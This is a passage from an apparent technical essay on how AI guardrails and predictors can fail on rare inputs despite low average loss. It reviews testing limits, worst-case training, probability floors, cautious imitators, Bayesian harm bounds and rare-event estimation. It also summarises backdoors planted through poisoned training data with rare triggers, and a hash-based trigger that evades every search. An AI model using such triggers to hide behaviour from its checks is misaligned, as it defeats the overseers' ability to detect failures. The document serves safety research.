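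The largest models tested with independent seeds are from the Delphi family, which has three seeds at each of eleven sizes. Between 447 million and 9.7 billion parameters, the estimated excess loss fell from 1.7 to 0.63 nats per token, while the divergence between seeds fell only from about 0.30 to 0.16. The larger models also had more training data. If the trend continues, halving the divergence would take about 32 times as many parameters, or about 150 times as many in the smaller Pythia family.

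Even so, these seeds are much closer together than their losses require. By the exact limit derived earlier, two predictors with an excess loss of 0.63 nats can differ by up to 0.85 in average TV distance. The Delphi seeds have a divergence of 0.16 nats, so the average distance between them is at most 0.28. Training seems to produce predictors from only a small part of the near-optimal set.

Models trained with different seeds agree partly because they make the same errors. At 9.7 billion parameters, pooling the predictions of even a very large number of these models would remove only about an eighth of the estimated excess loss. The models share the rest of the error, so a developer would not find it by comparing them.

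Models trained with different random seeds disagree more on unusual material. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested such models on chess games, chemical notation, folk tunes and formal proofs, and in some cases the disagreement was several times higher than on web text. These tests are a better stand-in for rare inputs than tests on rare tokens are. On web text, disagreement also shrank more slowly with model size for hard-to-predict tokens.

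Training one large model part of the way and then continuing it in several versions costs less than training several models from scratch. But versions that share the first half of their training disagree about 63% less than models trained from independent seeds, so a developer who compared only such versions would underestimate how much depends on the seed.

### Behaviour tied to a rare trigger

Random seeds produce accidental differences between models, but someone with influence over the training data can also introduce differences deliberately. Souly and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model can learn an unwanted behaviour that appears only when its input contains a rare trigger, while its ordinary performance stays the same. Training can therefore produce predictors that do well on average but fail in a rare context.

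This is weaker evidence about failures that nobody plants. The altered training data contained examples of the behaviour, so learning it lowered the training loss. The behaviour adds no excess loss on that data and is an error only relative to the clean data the developer meant to use. We therefore can't infer from this result how often training would produce such a failure if nothing in the data rewarded it, and the safety theorem for Scientist AI depends on that frequency.

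### What held-out loss can detect

Developers usually estimate a model's loss on held-out text, meaning text they did not use for training. If bad contexts make up a share f of the distribution, a test on n independent contexts misses all of them with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of meeting at least one, the test needs

n = ln(20)/f, or about 3/f.

That is about 3,000 contexts for a failure that occurs in one context in a thousand, and about 3 billion for a failure that occurs in one in a billion.

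By the same formula, if a test on n contexts finds no failures, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 4,662 tokens that Fehlauer and colleagues used would probably include a failure only if it affected at least one token in about 1,600. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues scored some of their models on 92,160 tokens, but these came from 96 web pages. If a failure depends on the subject of the page, the sample contains only 96 independent draws, and a failure that affected 3% of pages would have about a 5% chance of never appearing.

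A bad context can also go unnoticed when it comes up. The extreme predictor from earlier, which fails in one context in a billion, has an excess loss of 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ nats. Estimates of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's excess loss span a range about 25 million times as large.

A developer who compares two models on the same text doesn't need to know the floor, but random variation would remain. If the loss on a single token has a standard deviation of 2 nats, the average loss over 3 billion tokens has a standard error of about 0.00004 nats, more than 2,000 times the effect of the failure. Using the same text for both models would cancel this noise only to the extent that their losses are correlated.

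Checking each token's loss separately works better, because the failure appears as a single loss of 13.8 nats. But ordinary text also contains many improbable tokens, such as typing errors and serial numbers. If even one token in a million naturally has a loss that high, 3 billion tokens will contain about 3,000 of them, and the developer would have to work out which one came from a flaw in the model.

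Finding the failure by random testing therefore takes about as many inputs as encountering it in ordinary use, which is about three billion, or three days of use at a billion queries a day.

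## What would make the set smaller where it matters

Lowering the average loss helps least on rare inputs, and random testing finds failures there only about as fast as ordinary use does. Developers can instead change what training averages over, restrict which predictors training can produce, combine several predictors, or estimate failure rates without waiting for failures.

### More training weight for safety queries

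Requirement 5.17 of Bengio and colleagues is the rule mentioned earlier that gives safety-relevant queries a minimum share of training. If the designers set this share at τ_s, the budget argument gives

average KL on safety queries ≤ ε/τ_s.

Suppose safety queries naturally make up one query in 10,000, and the excess loss is ε = 10⁻³ nats. The average KL divergence on them could then be as high as 10 nats, which is almost no constraint. Raising their share of training to τ_s = 0.1 lowers the limit to 0.01 nats, so the average TV distance is at most 0.071. The limit for the other queries rises by only about 11%, because they still make up 0.9 of training. This assumes that training reaches the same ε with the new weights, which it may not if safety queries are harder.

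An average limit of 0.01 nats is still too weak for the guardrail. Reporting a risk of 10⁻⁶ when the true risk is 10⁻³ adds 0.0059 nats, so a Predictor could make this error on every safety query and stay within the limit. To confine the error to 1% of safety queries, the excess loss would have to be about 6 × 10⁻⁶ nats. Giving safety queries more weight cannot achieve this alone, because even if all of training went to them, an excess loss of 10⁻³ nats would still allow the error on 17% of them.

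A rare failure can also go unnoticed within the protected group, as shown earlier. Designers who foresee a particular kind of accident can reserve a share of training for it. But if they divide τ_s = 0.1 equally among a hundred kinds of accident, each gets 0.001 of training, and the limit for each is one nat.

The requirement also assumes that the designers have specified the harmful event H and can recognise the queries that bear on it, including every query whose released answer could change the probability of H. For an event such as escape from human oversight, it is hard to see how anyone could list these queries. The weights must also satisfy the symmetry condition described earlier, so designers can't give extra weight to one possible future without giving the same weight to its mirror image.

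### Training on the worst input

Worst-case training replaces the average over contexts with a maximum. If the KL divergence is at most ε in every context, Pinsker's inequality gives

TV ≤ √(ε/2) in every context,

however rare the context is and whatever the deployment distribution. At ε = 10⁻³ the distance is at most 0.022. The planner who picks the most promising of a million actions would then get one whose chance of success is at most 0.045 below the best.

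The protection for odds is weaker. If the true risk is 10⁻³, a predictor with a divergence of 10⁻³ nats can report a risk of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, about a sixth of the truth. If the true risk is 10⁻⁶, a predictor with the same divergence can report about 10⁻⁴⁴¹.

When the model class is too small to be accurate everywhere, worst-case training lowers average accuracy. The town forecaster who must give one number for all mornings does best on average with 0.22. Her excess loss is then 0.524 nats on overcast mornings and 0.145 nats on average. To minimise her worst-case excess loss, she would say 0.38, and her excess loss would be 0.206 nats on both kinds of morning, and therefore also on average.

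Finding the worst input is the harder problem. In practice, developers use adversarial training, in which they search for inputs that produce bad outputs and add them to the training data. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, notes that training against one search method generally gives little protection against another. The paper also describes a case where every search fails, in which a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. This 256-bit code is easy to compute, but finding an input that produces a chosen code is practically impossible. Any search would miss a failure with a trigger like this, so the guarantee would not hold even if training appeared to have converged.

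Worst-case training also needs the target probability for each input it finds, because a high loss may only mean that the outcome is hard to predict. If the town's forecaster minimises her largest expected loss rather than her largest excess loss, overcast mornings determine the maximum, because even a perfect forecast has an expected loss of 0.611 nats there. Once she is exactly right about them, she can give rain any probability from 0.002 to 0.445 on clear mornings without changing the maximum, so the optimum is no longer unique. To avoid this, she must subtract the loss of a perfect forecast in each context, which requires knowing the target. In Scientist AI, the target exists for nearly every query, but computing it is the Predictor's job.

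### Floors on predicted probabilities

A floor stops a predictor from giving any outcome a probability below some small κ. With two outcomes, every report then lies between κ and 1 − κ, so no report can understate a true risk δ by more than a factor of δ/κ. Like a bound on the logits, a floor also guarantees a minimum curvature in log-odds, here κ(1−κ). If the true probability lies in the same range and the excess loss in the context is ε,

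error in log-odds ≤ √( 2ε/(κ(1−κ)) ).

With κ = 10⁻³ and ε = 10⁻⁴, the error is at most 0.45, so the odds are wrong by a factor of at most 1.6. With κ = 10⁻⁶ and the same ε, the formula allows a factor of more than a million. A floor is therefore useful only if it is close to the smallest risk that matters.

When the true probability is below the floor, the predictor overstates it. In the earlier dam example, a €1,000 inspection would prevent a failure costing €10 billion. With a floor of 10⁻⁶, the predicted expected damage is never below €10,000, so the owner always pays for the inspection. The owner therefore never skips a needed inspection, but also inspects dams whose true chance of failure is one in a billion, where the expected damage is only €10.

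The bias grows with the number of outcomes. A floor of 10⁻⁶ for each of 50,000 tokens reserves 5% of the probability for tokens that may be impossible. Where one token is certain, this adds about 0.05 nats to the loss, nearly as much as the best estimate of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's entire excess loss. Text sampled from these probabilities would contain a random token about once every twenty tokens.

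In the Scientist AI guardrail, a floor would have the same limitations as the clipping described earlier. A floor built into the Predictor would also keep its loss above zero whenever the posterior is more extreme than the floor allows, unless the floor shrank during training.

A floor makes an imitator worse at constraining an agent, because it gives every action some probability, including actions the trusted person would never take. With κ = 10⁻⁶, an agent could take any single action and diverge from the imitator by at most 13.8 nats.

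### Acting on the most cautious of several predictors

Different near-optimal predictors may fail on different rare inputs. A system can run several of them and act on the highest estimate of harm, or abstain when they disagree. It then misses a danger only if every predictor misses it. If five predictors each miss 1% of dangerous releases and their misses are independent, all five miss only one dangerous release in ten billion. But false alarms add up. If each predictor wrongly blocks 1% of safe releases, the five together block about 5%.

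Two papers prove guarantees for idealised versions of this method. One is *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, by Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda, whose imitator asks the demonstrator for help when it is unsure. The imitator starts with a countable set of models of the demonstrator, gives each a prior weight, and updates the weights as it sees the demonstrator act. At each step it does the following:

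1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
2. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any kept model gives to it.
3. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator.

Suppose the imitator keeps two models. One gives "left" a probability of 0.9 and "right" 0.1, and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator goes left with probability 0.6, goes right with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.3. For two models, the probability of asking equals the total variation distance between them.

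The main assumption is that the true model of the demonstrator is in the set. If its prior weight is w, it stays among the kept models forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. The imitator then never takes an action with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. It also asks less and less often, because the expected sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking is at most

(number of actions) × (24/w + 12)/α³.

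A simulated travel agency shows how loose the limit above is. The imitator recommends restaurants to three clients, who leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. It has about half a million models of the human agent and uses α = 10⁻¹⁴. If every model starts with equal weight, the limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator queried the human agent only about 487 times on average, and no client left.

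The earlier limit on the probability of dangerous events is looser still, because it falls only with a power of the logarithm of the event's probability under the demonstrator. Over one run of the travel agency, it is informative only if the demonstrator gives the event a probability below about 10^(−3×10¹⁹). The simulation is better evidence than the theorem that the method could be practical. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call the dependence on α unfortunate and do not know whether a better bound exists.

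Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply the same selection rule to theories of the world and take the highest probability of harm instead of the lowest probability of an action. They again assume a countable set of theories in which the true one has positive prior weight w. If α < δw, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the kept theories,

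at every time and for every proposed action. The proof begins with the posterior weight of the true theory. Its reciprocal does not increase over time in expectation, so the weight has a probability of at most δ of ever falling below δw. As long as it stays above δw, it is also above α, and the rule keeps the true theory because the combined weight of any group of theories is at most one. The maximum over a group that includes the true theory cannot be lower than the true theory's own estimate.

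This bound does not require the data to be independent draws from one distribution, and it covers rare contexts as well as common ones, which no bound on average loss does. However, it is overly cautious. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested it as a guardrail on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that explodes if a reward is too high. The machine had 1,024 possible settings, so if they are equally likely at first, a 95% guarantee needs α below about 0.00005. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward, while explosions were frequent with α close to one. In between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories, sometimes with more explosions and sometimes with fewer.

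Both guarantees fail if all the group's members share an error. Suppose each of the five predictors above misses 1% of dangerous releases, and half of those misses are common to all five. The group then misses at least 0.5%, and adding more members of the same kind does not help. Shared errors are likely when the predictors learn from the same data with similar networks. The Delphi models trained from different seeds shared most of their estimated excess loss. On a rare query, all the members may be relying on the same pattern learned from common queries, even though it does not hold there. An agent that keeps proposing actions until the group accepts one will also tend to find dangerous actions that every member of the group misses.

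In the theorems, a shared error means that the true theory is missing from the set. The forum post *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* objects that the harm bound then guarantees nothing, and that checking whether the set contains an adequate theory is much the same problem the bound was meant to solve. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues partly answer this for independent data, where the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in KL divergence. But a theory can be very close in KL divergence and completely wrong about a rare danger, so this gives little protection where the bound is most needed. The objection seems right about harm but too strong about prediction in general.

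Both theorems also assume exact posterior weights, which a trained network would only approximate. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list correcting for these errors as an open problem.

### Estimating the probability of a rare failure

The remaining approach is to measure how often a given predictor fails, so that developers can reject it or train it further. Random testing takes about 3/f inputs to rule out a failure rate above f, and researchers have looked for ways to use fewer.

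Wu and Hilton devised the test that Parulekar and Liu later used, in which each method estimates how often a small language model ranks a chosen token first. Wu and Hilton found the true probabilities by running the model on about 4.3 billion inputs, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536.

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare event more common, then weights each result by the input's probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one. Extrapolation methods fit a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolate to the rare event. The main version splits each activation into two parts and treats the parts as independent, so 65,536 samples yield about 4.3 billion combinations. Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, though the main version of extrapolation also beat random sampling.

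Like adversarial training, importance sampling depends on finding examples of the failure. In the hash example it would return zero, although treating the hash as random immediately gives the right answer, about 10⁻⁷⁷. Extrapolation does not need an example, and a developer could also train a model to lower the extrapolated estimate, which could reduce failures that no search can find.

Later results confirm that both approaches have problems with the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu found that importance sampling often returned zero, while extrapolation returned estimates that were too high. Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps, much as a probability of 10⁻⁹ is the product of nine probabilities of 0.1. At each step, it keeps the activations closest to producing the token and generates new ones near them. Its estimates were less biased but more scattered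 from token to token. Some of the activations it generates may not correspond to any possible text, and all the tests used the same small models. Parulekar and Liu therefore offer it as a diagnostic and do not claim that it can certify a model as safe.

Researchers studying larger models have estimated a different probability, the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed request when it samples its answers at random. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most predictable answer. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

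One way to estimate the probability of a rare harmful answer is to alter the model's activations to make it less safe, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by the ratio of its probabilities under the original and altered models. This matches ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It can estimate a probability of about 10⁻⁴ from 500 answers, where ordinary sampling would usually find no harmful answer. Harmless-looking rewordings of the prompt can change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another.

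Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the probability p of a harmful answer to each tested request, then use these measurements to predict the largest p among many more untested requests. They assume that −ln p for the riskiest requests falls as a power of the number of requests, and fit this law to the ten highest measured values of p.

For example, suppose one request in 100 has a p above 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has a p above 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. Applying the same factor twice more gives 4.5 for one request in 10,000 and 3.4 for one in 100,000, so the riskiest of 100,000 requests should have a p of about 0.0004.

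When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. In their tests of the highest risk, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the requests. Their method assumes that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution, and that the riskiest requests in the test resemble the even riskier ones outside it. It would not detect the failure of a predictor that is exactly right except in one context in a billion, because the first 900 contexts would contain no sign of the failure.

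All these methods require a test for bad outputs, such as checking for a particular token or using a second model to judge harmfulness. This works for dangerous instructions, but the guardrail typically fails by giving a low probability where the posterior gives a higher one, and no test can detect that from the output alone.

### What designers need to know in advance

| Remedy | What it limits | What designers must know about the stakes | What else it requires |
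|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training weight | Average error on a chosen group of queries | Which queries matter | A low excess loss under the new weights |
| Worst-case training | Error on every input | Nothing | A search that finds the worst inputs, and the right answers on them |
| Probability floors | How far a report can understate a risk | The smallest risk that matters | Tolerance for exaggerated small risks |
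| Cautious imitator | Probability of events the demonstrator would almost never cause | Nothing | A demonstrator to ask, and the true model in the set |
| Cautious harm estimate | Understated risk on any query | What counts as harm | The true theory in the set |
| Rare-event estimation | Nothing directly; it measures how often a failure occurs | How to recognise a bad output | A known input distribution, or test requests that resemble deployment |

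Remedies that can be used with little knowledge of which errors matter tend to require the most knowledge of the right answers. Worst-case training protects every input equally, but only if the target is available for any input the search finds. Giving important queries extra weight requires only the same kind of training signal as before, but it protects only the queries that designers thought to include.

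Some of these methods would make up for each other's weaknesses when combined. Rare-event estimates could show which groups of queries deserve more weight, and a cautious group of predictors could help with queries that nobody foresaw. But extra weight, cautious harm estimates and rare-event estimation all require someone to have described the harm beforehand. The cautious imitator doesn't need such a description, because its guarantee applies to any event that would have been improbable enough with the demonstrator in charge.
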